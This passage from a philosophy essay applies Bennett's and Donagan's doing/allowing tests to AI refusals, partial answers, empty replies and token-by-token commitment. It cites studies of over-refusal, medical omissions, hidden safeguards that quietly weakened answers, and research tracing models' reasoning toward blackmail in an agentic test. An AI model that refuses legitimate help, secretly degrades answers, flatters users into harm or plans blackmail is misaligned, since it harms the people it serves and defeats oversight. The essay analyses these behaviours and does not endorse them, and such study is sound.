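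Bennett's repair is to use Donagan's test, in which we imagine the person present but not exercising her agency. For the model, we imagine that the farmer has opened the app and typed his question, but nothing the model computes reaches him. If he goes on waiting, he dies, so Donagan's test gives the same result as the random-text standard. Bennett thought people are confident that something is an allowing only when it counts as one on both tests. If he was right, the farmer's case is a secure example of allowing.

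Classing the refusal as an allowing is less secure if the farmer reacts differently to noise. Suppose he would have taken a screen of gibberish as a sign that the app was broken, and rung the helpline. Nearly every string the model could have produced would then have saved him, since nearly all of them are gibberish. The calm, fluent refusal is one of the few that wouldn't, because he accepts it as final and gives up, so Bennett's test now classes it as a doing.

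That seems right if the refusal told him to wait until the surgery opened in the morning, because then its wording stopped him from phoning. It is harder to accept if the reply was only "I can't help with that", which gave him no reason to stop looking. Excluding gibberish from the count wouldn't change the result, because a coherent but irrelevant answer, such as a pancake recipe, would also have persuaded him that the app was broken. So whether a bare refusal is a doing can depend on how its reader would have treated an irrelevant answer, which few developers would think to check.

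### Refusals that cause harm by their wording

Suppose the farmer's sister has found a copy of the leaflet and is driving over with it, and will arrive in time. The model falsely tells him that no antidote to this pesticide exists. He believes it, rings her to say there is no point in coming, and dies. Hardly any other string would have made him stop her, so the model's part in his death is a doing, even if the reply began "I'm sorry, but I can't help."

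If there is no sister, the man will die unless the model gives the dose, and the model tells him the same lie. Random text would also have left him to die, so this time the model merely allowed his death, just as it did when it politely refused. Many people will feel that lying to a dying man is worse than refusing him. Bennett's test is compatible with that view, because the model did make him believe something false in his last hours, even though the lie made no difference to whether he died.

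An insurer might pass each customer's message to a model and use a program to process the reply. If the reply contains "I can't help with", the program marks the message as abusive and cancels the customer's claim. It sends any other unclear reply to a clerk. When the model uses that phrase to refuse a harmless question about hospital bills, the customer loses her claim. If the phrase is four tokens long, only about 6 × 10⁻²⁰ of all 100-token strings contain it. Almost none of the model's possible replies would have cancelled the claim, so Bennett's test classes the refusal as a doing.

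A second insurer's program cancels every claim unless the reply contains an approval code. The model sends the same refusal, and another woman loses her claim. Nearly all strings would have led to the cancellation, so the model allowed it. This distinction is reasonable because the second claim, like the vehicle in Stayback, was heading for a bad outcome unless something stopped it. But if both models only ever produce approvals and refusals, the two systems cancel the same claims. The verdicts differ because the programs would respond differently to strings they never receive.

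Developers also run separate programs, called classifiers, that check requests or replies and block some of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes additional safeguards that prevent the model from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. If a classifier blocks every reply that states a dose, nothing the model could have written would have saved the farmer, so its refusal is irrelevant to his death, just as the Emperor of Japan is irrelevant to the gate being open.

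If the model does write the dose, and the classifier blocks a reply that the software would otherwise have shown, blocking it is a doing. It stops help that was on its way, much as cancelling the emergency alert did. The farmer may see the same apology whether the model refused or the classifier blocked its answer, so to apply the test we would have to know which program stopped him from getting the dose.

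### Partial answers and missing warnings

A reply can also help someone only partly. Suppose the antidote works only if the farmer takes a second dose four hours after the first, and the model mentions only the first. He takes that dose and dies the next morning instead of that evening. Nearly every string would have led to his death, so the model allowed him to die. But very few strings would have kept him alive until morning, so the model made him die in the morning rather than the evening, which is an odd but accurate description of a failed rescue.

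Missing warnings come out in two ways. A woman who takes a blood thinner asks a model what to take for a headache. The model recommends a painkiller that is dangerous in combination with it and leaves out the warning. She takes the painkiller because of the reply and starts to bleed. The weakest fact that explains the bleeding is that the model recommended the painkiller *without* the warning. Let *a* be the share of outputs that recommend the painkiller, and *w* the share of those that also contain the warning. The share of outputs that harm her is

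a × (1 − w)

which can't be larger than *a*. If *a* is 10⁻⁷⁶, the model's part in the bleeding is a doing, however few of the recommendations contain a warning.

Suppose instead that she has already decided to take the painkiller and asks only whether to take it with food. The model correctly says yes and doesn't mention the blood thinner. She would have taken the painkiller after almost any reply, so the model allowed the bleeding. Both replies omit the same warning, but only the first also created the danger she needed to be warned about.

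Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, gives a realistic example of partial help. He wrote 60 medical scenarios, collected 3,600 replies from six models, and scored harm from omissions separately from harm from errors. In one scenario, a patient has ten days of a sedative left, her psychiatrist has retired, and she asks for a schedule for reducing the dose. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to give one in all five graded replies, but it warned her that stopping suddenly is dangerous and suggested ways to get a short prescription. When a psychiatrist presented the same case, all five replies gave a schedule.

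If the patient has a seizure because she has no schedule, the model allowed the seizure. What it told the psychiatrist doesn't change this, because the schedule was among its possible outputs anyway. But that answer does suggest that the model couldn't be excused on grounds of ignorance.

We should be cautious about how much harm such replies do. On Gringras's scale of omission harm, which runs from 0 to 4, replies to the patient averaged 2.0 and replies to the psychiatrist 0.2, but Opus 4.6 was scoring its own replies. Gemini 3 Flash, the independent judge, gave all ten replies a zero, using a rubric that caps the score at 1 if a reply offers a workable way forward. Across the 22 pairs of scenarios, the average gap between Opus's replies to patients and its replies to doctors was 0.65 by its own scoring and only 0.06 by Gemini's. Gringras also says that no guideline validates the ten-day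 schedule in his reference answer.

Users can lose help without seeing a refusal. Levytam (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*, reports that Anthropic removed undisclosed safeguards from Claude Fable 5 in June. A Russian news report, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), adds that the safeguards applied for two days to requests about developing advanced language models. The possible methods included rewriting the user's prompt and steering the model's behaviour from inside, and users saw no warning. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards affected about 0.03 per cent of traffic and called hiding them a mistake.

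If a user's project stalls because the model gave her a weaker answer, the model allowed it to stall, since random text wouldn't have moved the project forward either. If she mistakes the weak answer for a good one and spends a month building on it, the wasted month is the model's doing, and an open refusal would have prevented it. In both cases, what the engineers did counts as a doing if the model would otherwise have given her a good answer. Hardly any of their possible movements would have installed the hidden measures, just as hardly any of Bennett's would have told his accountant not to send the money.

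### How often do models withhold help?

Developers report low refusal rates for harmless requests. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08 per cent of the harmless requests in one of its tests. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) said that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests". Results are more mixed in cybersecurity. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused harmless requests more often than Sonnet 4.6 in cyber-related coding tests, though it was also much better at refusing malicious ones. For Opus 5.5, the company temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce how many harmless uses its classifiers flag.

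Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, found much higher refusal rates for a different kind of request. They used a model to write 1,290 messages from people, such as a journalist under authoritarian censorship, who want help getting round a rule. In most cases, the rule was unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or imposed by someone with no right to impose it, or the user had a good reason for an exception. The rest involved fair rules, as controls. Automated checks rejected any case where a reasonable person might defend the bad rule, or where the user's method, such as forgery, gave a separate reason to refuse.

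They sent the messages to 18 model configurations from seven families, and another model sorted the replies into three types. A reply *helps* if it contains advice the user could act on. A *hard refusal* declines with little discussion. A *deflection* is a longer reply that may offer sympathy or general information but still leaves the user unable to do what she asked about. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these classifications and agreed closely with them.

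The models helped people evade the rule in only 24.6 per cent of the cases where it didn't deserve compliance, and in 4.2 per cent of the controls. They withheld help 59.6 per cent of the time even when an automated check found that helping required no independently dangerous knowledge. The rate of help with evading bad rules ranged from 7.7 per cent for a small version of GPT-5.4 to 58.0 per cent for Grok 4, which also helped people evade a third of the fair rules.

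These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because its tests use harmless requests, while those in *Blind Refusal* involve breaking rules, and the models may be reacting to that. The cases in *Blind Refusal* are also synthetic and the injustices obvious, so 75 per cent isn't an estimate of how often models refuse real users.

Bennett's test usually classes hard refusals and deflections the same way. If the journalist remains unable to publish, the model allowed this in either case, because a random string would not have helped her either. But deflections can cause harm in more ways because they contain more content. According to *Blind Refusal*, a Philosophy of Computing newsletter about the paper, models often suggest confronting the authority openly or going through official channels. If the journalist complains to the ministry on a model's advice and the police arrest her, the model's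 part in her arrest is a doing, and a flat refusal would have been safer for her.

As with the careful and careless models in the tablets case, the rate of refusal doesn't affect these verdicts by string count.

### Omissions in medical advice

Medical researchers already sort models' errors into omissions and commissions. The most detailed attempt is by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*. They based 100 cases on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and added ten variants of each. Doctors, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a scale from 1 to 9. A model makes an error of omission if its plan leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if its plan recommends one rated 3 or lower.

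In the current version of the study, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 per cent, depending on the model. Omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues also calculated that an imaginary adviser that never recommends anything would have potential for severe harm in 37 per cent of cases. Random text would score about the same, since it recommends nothing either. The 37 per cent figure is therefore close to a measure of Bennett's standard of comparison, and every model they tested had a lower rate.

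The high share of omissions should be interpreted with caution, because the model that graded the plans often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a consultant might reasonably leave to the patient's own doctor.

An omission in this study isn't always an allowing. Wu and colleagues check whether the plan includes an action. The absence of an action is a negative fact about the text, because nearly all strings leave out any given recommendation. But Bennett's test also depends on what the doctor would have done after reading something else. If we assume that a doctor who received gibberish would ignore it and use her own judgement, there are four simple cases.

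| The model's plan | What the doctor would have done on her own | Wu and colleagues | Bennett's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out an urgent test | Not ordered it | Omission | Allowing |
| Leaves out an urgent test, and she takes the plan as complete | Ordered it | Omission | Doing |
| Recommends a harmful drug, and she prescribes it | Not prescribed it | Commission | Doing |
| Recommends a harmful drug, and she prescribes it | Prescribed it | Commission | Allowing |

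In the second row, the doctor would have ordered the test if the model had printed nonsense. She drops it because the plan looks complete and doesn't mention it. Very few strings look like a complete plan, so the model's part in the harm is a doing. Wu and colleagues warn that a trusted answer with something missing looks identical to a comprehensive one. In calculating their harm figures, they also assume that people follow the plan as if it were complete. Under that assumption, some of the errors they count as omissions would be doings on Bennett's test.

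One of their own cases could fall in the third row or the fourth. A woman with advanced skin cancer has had a severe reaction to an infusion, and her next dose is due in two weeks. The weaker of two sample replies suggests going ahead with extra medication as a precaution, while the stronger one says to cancel the dose. Suppose the doctor follows the weaker reply and the patient has a worse reaction. If the doctor would otherwise have cancelled the infusion, the model's advice was a doing. If the doctor would have gone ahead unless someone intervened, the model only allowed the second reaction, even though it explicitly recommended the infusion.

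This last verdict is the problem of the two assassins again. Woollard's version of the test avoids it if the doctor went ahead because the model told her to, since few outputs would have made it true that she went ahead for that reason. The omissions are harder to classify, because they depend on how doctors read a plan. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 doctors wrote plans for six cases each, some with access to GPT-5.4. The doctors often left out the model's good suggestions and included good actions it had missed, so they didn't simply copy its plan. To find out how many of the model's omissions were doings, we would need to know how often doctors dropped something they had meant to do because the model hadn't mentioned it. A study could measure this by having them write one plan before seeing the model's and another afterwards.

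## Is silence a doing or an allowing?

A language model's refusal is still text, but a model can also end its turn without writing anything, which is the closest it comes to keeping still. Critics have objected to Bennett's treatment of stillness since at least 1971, as Woollard notes, because under his test a person who stays completely still sometimes counts as having done something.

### Empty replies and missing tool calls

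Every successful reply from one of Anthropic's Claude models comes with a *stop reason*, a label that records why the text ended. The most common label, "end_turn", means the model finished its reply. According to *Stop reasons and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, such a reply is sometimes empty, with only two or three tokens and no content. This typically happens after a tool has returned a result. If a programmer adds a line of text after every result, the user appears to speak each time, and the model continues the pattern by ending its turn. Sending the empty reply back doesn't help. As a last resort, Anthropic suggests adding a new message, such as "Please continue".

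A model can also write a reply but leave out a tool call. The surrounding software runs a tool when the reply is labelled "tool_use", and in Anthropic's sample code for tool use, any other label ends the task. Suppose a clean-up program is about to delete a project folder, and the model writes "I'll cancel it now" but never produces the call. The tool that would cancel the deletion then doesn't run. It also doesn't run if the reply reaches its length limit halfway through the call, or if the model gets the format wrong.

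Sometimes other software removes what the model wrote. Anthropic's label "refusal" comes from its safety classifiers. When the model itself declines in words, its reply normally ends with "end_turn" instead. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* shows a reply that a classifier cut off after "Hello..", with no message explaining why. Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* warns that a reply may have no content if a safety filter blocks it. The user's screen may then be blank even though the model wrote a full answer. It may also be blank because the request failed with an error and there was no reply.

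A reply of only spaces and line breaks looks empty but contains tokens. If 100 of the 200,000 tokens are invisible, about 10²⁰⁰ replies of 100 tokens look blank, and only one reply is empty. Even so, blank-looking replies are only about one in 10³³⁰ of all possible replies of that length.

### Henry and the dust

In 1980, Bennett described a man called Henry in a sealed room with fine metallic dust in the air. If Henry keeps perfectly still for two minutes, some of the dust will settle and close a tiny electric circuit, but any movement will prevent this. Bennett left his audience to decide what the circuit would set off.

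Warren Quinn used this kind of case against Bennett in a 1989 paper, *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, which argues that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. In Quinn's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the circuit sets off an explosion that kills Bill. Quinn paired it with a case in which a motion detector sets off the explosion if Henry moves, and Bill is safe if Henry keeps still.

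Keeping still is a single point in Henry's square. In the dust case, it is the only point that leads to Bill's death, so by Bennett's test Henry's stillness is a doing. In the detector case, every other point leads to Bill's death, so if Henry waves an arm and blows Bill up, by the same test he merely allows Bill to die. Most people would say the opposite in both cases.

Quinn also asked what Henry may do to save five other people. Keeping still in the dust case seems permissible if that is the only way to save them, even though Bill will die, but setting off the motion detector to save them doesn't. If doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, both judgements fit the usual classification and conflict with Bennett's.

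Bennett could have avoided the dust case by leaving stillness out of the square. All of Henry's remaining options would then have kept the circuit open, making him irrelevant to the explosion. Bennett rejected this because Henry seems clearly responsible for what his stillness brings about. Leaving the empty reply out of a model's output space would have the same drawback.

Bennett could find only one argument for treating stillness as negative. It came from Leibniz, who wrote that movement comes in degrees whereas all states of rest are equal. Bennett thought this supported his own view, because if there is only one way to be at rest, "Henry moves" rules out a single possibility and gives us almost no information. Leibniz's point about rest holds for language models, since all empty replies are the same string.

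### Sitting on someone's chest

Bennett thought people see stillness as allowing because they are used to it being in the larger region of possible movements. For most upshots that interest us, keeping still is one of the many movements that make no difference, and it is hard to invent a case where it is almost the only way to bring something about. People therefore assume that stillness is in the larger region in the dust case too.

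He also gave an example of causing harm by staying still. A man finds himself sitting on a woman's chest. Any movement would relieve the pressure enough for her to breathe, but he stays where he is and she suffocates. Few people would say he merely let her die.

This example refutes the slogan that you can't do anything by doing nothing. It is weaker evidence that the number of alternatives matters, because the man's weight kills her, whereas no comparable force passes from Henry to Bill. Someone who thinks that doing harm requires a physical force running from the agent to the victim would call the man's case a doing and Henry's an allowing, as would most people.

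In his other reply, Bennett imagined that Henry has a terrible itch and can hardly bear to keep still, but sweats and strains to stay still because he wants the circuit to close. If he succeeds, it feels more natural to say that he made it close. Bennett explained the change with Alan Donagan's test, which depends on whether the upshot would have happened if the person hadn't exercised her agency.

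On Donagan's view, a woman's head can move in three ways. A brick can hit it, she can nod, or she can feel a sneeze coming and let it happen. She intervenes only when she nods. When she lets herself sneeze, she abstains from intervening even though her head moves, so abstaining is not the same as keeping still. Henry allows the dust to settle if he is relaxed, because he would have stayed still without exercising his agency. If he has an itch, he would otherwise have moved, so his stillness is an intervention.

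The two tests give different verdicts on several of these cases. The verdict on the chest case under Donagan's test depends on the assumption that the man would have stayed where he was if he had lost consciousness.

| Case | Bennett's test | Donagan's test | Usual intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed Henry keeps still and the dust settles | Doing | Allowing | Allowing |
| Henry keeps still despite a terrible itch | Doing | Doing | Doing, if Bennett is right |
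| Relaxed Henry waves an arm at the detector | Allowing | Doing | Doing |
| A man keeps still on someone's chest | Doing | Allowing | Doing |
| In Stayback, John keeps still by suppressing a spasm that would have moved the rock into place | Allowing | Doing | Allowing, if Bennett is right |

Bennett concluded that people use both ideas and have no settled way to classify cases where they conflict. In the case of relaxed Henry, the conflict lets people apply the rule of thumb that rest is allowing and motion is doing.

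When someone asked Bennett what it would take for him to accept defeat, he answered that an intuition against his analysis isn't a rival analysis, and that he thought people had a sound distinction but sometimes strayed from it. This is a fair reply to anyone who relies only on intuition. But Donagan's test is a rival analysis, and it gives the usual answer in both of Quinn's cases. The last two rows of the table are the best evidence that Donagan's test isn't simply better than Bennett's.

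### When nobody hears from the model

Most harmful silences are easy to classify. Suppose a walker tells a model that he is about to cross a frozen lake, and his message includes a weather report showing that the ice is too thin. The model ends its turn without writing anything, and he crosses and drowns. Only a warning would have stopped him, and nearly all the strings the model could have written contain no warning, so the model allowed his death. It would also have allowed his death if it had refused in words. Failing to make the call that cancels the clean-up program is an allowing for the same reason.

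The counterpart of the dust case needs a more unusual system. Suppose a model monitors a hospital's oxygen supply at night. A timer closes the main valve unless the model sends a message every ten minutes, because the designers wanted the valve to close if the model crashed during a fire. Any text resets the timer. One night the software prompts the model for a report, the model ends its turn without writing anything, the valve closes and a patient dies.

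Of the model's roughly 10⁵³⁰ possible replies, only the empty one would have let the timer run out. Any other reply, even "zzz", would have saved the patient. If we apply Bennett's test by counting strings, the model's silence is therefore a doing. Yet it is more natural to say that the model allowed the valve to close.

Three of the four measures below give the same result here as the string count, which we might otherwise doubt because it gave a poor result when a long reply blocked the ship's radio.

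| How we measure the options | Share that are silent | Silence while the timer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every string counts equally | about 10⁻⁵³⁰ | Doing |
| A program picks each token at random, end marker included | 1 in 200,001 | Doing |
| Every length from 0 to 100 tokens counts equally | 1 in 101 | Doing, if 99 per cent is "nearly all" |
| The model either writes something or doesn't | 1 in 2 | No verdict |

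The second row shows that picking tokens at random isn't exactly equivalent to counting strings, because a random program sometimes stops early. The difference matters only when an upshot depends on very short replies. In the last row, the silence doesn't count as a doing, but only because all the texts the model could have written are merged into one option. If we merged John's movements in the same way, Bennett's test couldn't classify Stayback.

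The verdict is less stable for models that reason before they reply. In many recent models, the user doesn't see this reasoning, and a special token marks where the reply starts. Suppose only text in the reply resets the timer. The special token then raises the same problem as "HALT" in the greenhouse log. With a limit of 100 tokens, hardly any possible outputs contain the special token, so by string count the model's silence is now an allowing. Raising the limit to a million tokens makes it a doing again, because nearly all possible outputs then contain the special token. Yet the length limit seems irrelevant to the model's part in the patient's death.

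### When any message does harm

Suppose a woman is hiding in a wardrobe while a burglar searches her flat. Her phone is on loud, and any message will make it ring. A model that sends her reminders writes "Don't forget to buy milk", and the burglar hears the phone and attacks her. Every output except the empty one would have given her away, so by Bennett's test the model merely allowed the attack.

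The test's answer is as hard to accept here as in the detector case. Woollard's version of the test doesn't help, because the content of the message is an unnecessary detail. The burglar found the woman because the model sent a message, and nearly all possible outputs would have made it true that the model sent one.

Some silences have an agreed meaning. Suppose a pharmacy asks a model to check prescriptions and to reply only if it sees a problem. The software holds the drug if it receives any text and releases it if the reply is empty. The model returns an empty reply for a fatal combination of drugs. By string count, releasing them is a doing, and here most people would probably agree, because an empty reply is how the model approves a prescription.

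Bennett might welcome this as a more natural example than the dust, but we seem to be persuaded by the agreed meaning of the silence. If the software held the drug only when the reply contained the token "HOLD", about 99.95 per cent of 100-token strings would release it, and the model's silence would count as an allowing under the test. Yet the model would still be approving the prescription by sending an empty reply.

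### Silence without effort

Bennett's explanation of why stillness looks like allowing also applies to models. In most systems an empty reply has the same effect as any other unhelpful reply, so it usually lies in the larger region of possible replies. That might explain why we say that the model let the oxygen valve close, but it doesn't show that we are wrong to say so.

The chest case is harder to transfer. Suppose the software gives a model sole control of a patient's ventilator until the model next writes something, so a nurse can't adjust the machine in the meantime. The model returns an empty reply, the nurse stays locked out, and the patient suffocates. Under Bennett's test, this is a doing. But the software keeps the nurse out, whereas the man on the woman's chest crushes her with his own body. Someone who doubts Bennett's verdict on the dust could therefore doubt this one too.

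A model also has no counterpart to Henry's straining. Henry has to keep still for two minutes, and he could give way at any moment. The model needs only one token to end its turn. The software then stops running it, and it can't produce more text until the software calls it again. Ending the turn takes about as much computing as writing a word, even if the model has only a one in a million chance of returning an empty reply.

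We could make the silence last by having the software call the model once a second for two minutes. If the model had a 95 per cent chance of staying silent on each call, it would stay silent on all 120 in only about 0.2 per cent of trials. A long silence would therefore be unlikely, but the model still wouldn't have to resist anything to stay silent.

Donagan's test, which imagines the agent's agency switched off, raises a further difficulty. Henry's body might still twitch or scratch without his agency, but a language model has no body that would carry on without it, and all its output comes from the same computation. If that computation were idle, the result would usually be the same as an empty reply. Donagan's test therefore disagrees with Bennett's about the oxygen timer, where Donagan's makes silence an allowing, and about the wardrobe, where Donagan's makes the message a doing. By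 Bennett's own account, people have no settled way to apply the distinction in these cases.

Bennett's and Donagan's tests can agree about a model's silence if the software treats a failed request differently from an empty reply. Anthropic's guide tells programmers to make this distinction, because a failed request returns an error code and an empty reply doesn't. Suppose the hospital's software calls an engineer whenever a request fails. An empty reply counts as a successful request, so the software doesn't call him. If the model hadn't run at all, the request would have failed, the engineer would have kept the valve open, and the patient would have lived. The model's silence is therefore a doing on Donagan's test as well as on Bennett's.

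Silence seems easiest to accept as a doing in this version, although the model made no effort to stay silent. Henry's effort to stay still despite his itch may have mattered only because it showed that he would otherwise have moved and kept the circuit open. Similarly, the engineer would have saved the patient if the model hadn't returned a reply.

In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard (2012) suggests applying tests like Donagan's to the relevant fact rather than to the harm. For example, if the assassin Sassan had never existed, it wouldn't be true that he pulled the trigger, so pulling it is an action. It would still be true that he didn't shoot his backup, Baxter, so not shooting him is an inaction.

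Applied to a model, this gives the usual answers. If the model had never run, it still wouldn't have sent the timer a message, so its silence is an inaction. Sending the woman a reminder about milk is an action, because the model couldn't have done that without running. In the version with the engineer, the relevant fact is that the model returned an empty reply. It couldn't have done that without running either, so this silence counts as an action.

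The suggestion is harder to apply to people. If Henry had never existed, "Henry didn't move" would be true in one sense, but false in the sense Bennett uses, because his square contains only facts that require Henry to exist. We could ask instead what would have been true if Henry had merely lost his agency. Keeping still in the dusty room would then be an inaction, as most people would say. But so would continuing to sit on a woman's chest, because a man who lost consciousness there would still be sitting on it. For a model, "if it had never run" is clearer, and the operator can often test it by switching the model off. But this version of the test no longer depends on how many other outputs the model could have produced.

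## Does the verdict change between a token, a reply and a whole task?

Bennett draws his square for a single moment. In Push it is the moment when John pushes the vehicle, and in Stayback it is the last moment when he could usefully have moved the rock. Woollard draws hers for an interval, from t₁ to t₂, because pushes and kicks take time. The length of the interval hardly matters for John, since a push takes a second or two and the verdict stays the same if the interval lasts three.

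So far we have mostly drawn the model's square for one whole reply. We could also draw it for the next token, for the rest of a reply the model has already begun, or for a task that takes hundreds of replies. The verdict on the same words sometimes changes depending on which of these we choose.

### One token at a time

Suppose a model controls the sluice gates on a river. If the first five tokens of a reply are "open", "gate", "three", "fully" and "now", the software opens gate three at once and floods a campsite. The model should have opened gate two.

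In general, if harm needs *k* particular tokens in order and the model has already written *j* of them, the share of continuations that lead to harm is

V^−(k−j)

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Here *k* is 5 and V is 200,000. The last column of the table gives an assumed probability that the model will go on to complete the command.

| Written so far | Share of continuations that open gate three | Probability that the model opens it |
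|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.02 |
| open | 6 × 10⁻²² | 0.02 |
| open gate | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.02 |
| open gate three | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.95 |
| open gate three fully | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 |
| open gate three fully now | 1 | 1 |

If we count strings, writing each of the five tokens is a doing. Even before the last one, 199,999 of every 200,000 continuations would have kept gate three closed. After the last one, every continuation leads to the flood, so the square has no dividing line and the test has nothing left to classify. Any apology the model then adds is irrelevant to the flood.

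Allowing for different wordings makes little difference. If *m* tokens would work at each position, the share is (m/V)^(k−j). With thirty choices at each position, as in the tablets case, the share is 0.00015 when only the last token remains.

But the string count doesn't show where the model went wrong. Every token multiplies the share by 200,000, even "open" and "gate", which would also have begun the correct command. The probability stays at 0.02 until the model writes "three", then jumps.

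If the square contained only the possible next tokens, we would have to ask what the model would have written after each one, because a first token can't flood a campsite by itself. We would then be treating the model's own later tokens as part of its surroundings.

This causes trouble with the careless model, which recommends four tablets 98 per cent of the time. Suppose its reply begins with "Give". If it had begun with "He" or "Your", the model would almost certainly have recommended four tablets anyway. If the same is true of nearly every other first token, writing "Give" only counts as allowing the harm. The model's later tokens are like Baxter, the second assassin, because they would bring about the harm if the first token didn't. A one-token square therefore lets the model's habits affect the verdict even when we count every token equally. To prevent this, we have to extend the square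 to the point where the harm is settled.

### After an agreeing first phrase

A man tells a model that his heart tablets make him tired, and asks whether he is right to stop taking them. Before the model replies, the probability that it will tell him to stop is 0.02. It begins "You're absolutely right", which wouldn't have persuaded him by itself but raises the probability to 0.95. It then tells him to stop tonight. He does, and he has a heart attack.

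Under probability weighting, the harmful advice is a doing if we draw the square before the reply begins. If we draw it after the first phrase, 95 per cent of the outputs lead to the heart attack, so if 95 per cent counts as "nearly all", the rest of the reply allows the heart attack. The verdict of allowing is no more credible here than it was for the careless model, because the man stopped taking his tablets when he read the instruction to stop.

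The first phrase is still important, because someone watching the words appear could predict the ending from it. The probability of an outcome before a phrase is the average of its probabilities after each possible phrase, weighted by how likely the phrases are. So if the agreeing phrase raises the probability of harm from 0.02 to 0.95, the model can begin that way at most 0.02/0.95 of the time, or about 2 per cent. The harmful outcome carries 5.6 bits of information, and all but 0.07 of them arrive with the first phrase. Even after that phrase, though, the model could have continued "to be worried, but please ring your doctor before you stop".

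The nearest human case is a variant of Push that Bennett described in 1993, in which Agent feels the start of a muscular spasm that will make his body shove the vehicle. He could suppress it, but he lets it happen. Donagan's test counts this as allowing the vehicle to roll, because it would have rolled without his agency, but Bennett's test counts it as making the vehicle roll, because only a fairly specific kind of movement would have started it. Bennett suspected that few people would be comfortable saying that Agent allows the vehicle to roll.

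Once the model has written its agreeing phrase, it is also heading for harm unless something changes its course. But there is even less reason to say that it merely allows the rest of the reply, because it produces the end in the same way as the beginning, whereas a spasm can move a man's body without his agency.

### Where an outcome becomes likely

Researchers can find these jumps by *resampling*, or going back to a point in a model's text and having it write many new endings from there. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, using GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, including maths problems and short stories. They had the model write one answer, then went back to each token and considered up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5 per cent. They generated 30 endings from each alternative and weighted the results by probability. This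 took about a million tokens per answer, so they tested only about 30 questions for each task.

They then used a statistical model to look for abrupt changes in the likely outcome. They found at least one in 63 per cent of the questions in which GPT-3.5 had to join the last letters of several names, 27 per cent of the questions in one set of maths problems, 7 per cent of the stories, and none of the questions about coin flips. In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the likeliest until the model wrote "Mia". After that, the likeliest answer was Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. Some changes happened at less obvious places, such as an opening bracket.

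Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled from whole sentences. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, and ten maths problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect attempt at each problem. The attempts averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 endings and compared the results when the model wrote that sentence with the results when it wrote one with a different meaning. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt affected the final answer more than sentences that did calculations.

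In one attempt, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence, where it decided to convert the number to decimal first. This decision made the correct answer, 19, much more likely. The researchers would have missed the effect if they had made the model answer right after that sentence, because it hadn't yet done the conversion.

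The method also works for harmful choices. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's study of agentic misalignment. From each of four models, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail, and they generated 100 endings for each sentence. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect on whether it chose blackmail than sentences about self-preservation, which had almost none.

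When the researchers replaced a sentence, the model often expressed the same idea later, so they kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, while important planning statements were harder to remove. This is evidence that the problem with one-token squares is real and affects sentences too. If the model would have written the plan three sentences later anyway, a square that covers only one sentence may classify writing the plan as allowing rather than doing.

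Sometimes there is no clear turning point. Macar and colleagues also gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and selected 40 on which the hint worked. For each question, they took reasoning that the hint had influenced but that didn't mention it, and copied longer and longer pieces of it into a prompt without the hint. The model became more likely to give the wrong answer as the pieces got longer, and the increase was usually gradual. Under probability weighting, the verdict on a harmful answer would shift just as gradually.

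In *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured the probabilities directly instead of resampling. They asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and told it to write several lines before its verdict. At each token, they calculated how strongly it favoured "yes" or "no". They counted its preference as settled once it gave the eventual answer a probability of at least 88 per cent, relative to the other answer, and didn't switch afterwards. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, depending on the question's type and wording. The model also settled early on some wrong answers.

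*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that models reach stable commitment near the end of their written arithmetic. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because this paper counts a model as committed only if it would give the *correct* answer at every later checkpoint.

None of these experiments measures the string count, because they concern what a model is likely to write. Bigelow and colleagues mention that forcing the word "coconut" into a story could also change how it continues, but they exclude such words because they want to study tokens the model is likely to produce. Almost all strings in the full output space are made of tokens they would exclude. We also can't tell from 100 sampled endings whether a share is 10⁻⁷⁶ or zero.

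Resampling is more useful for deciding when to check a model's work. Bogdan and colleagues count a model as converged on an answer once more than 98 per cent of new endings agree. A check before that point is more likely to change the answer.

### A task with many tool calls

A company asks a model to tidy its file server, which takes fifty tool calls. The model's third call schedules the payroll folder for deletion in two hours. The model could cancel the deletion with any later call before then, but it doesn't, and the folder is deleted.

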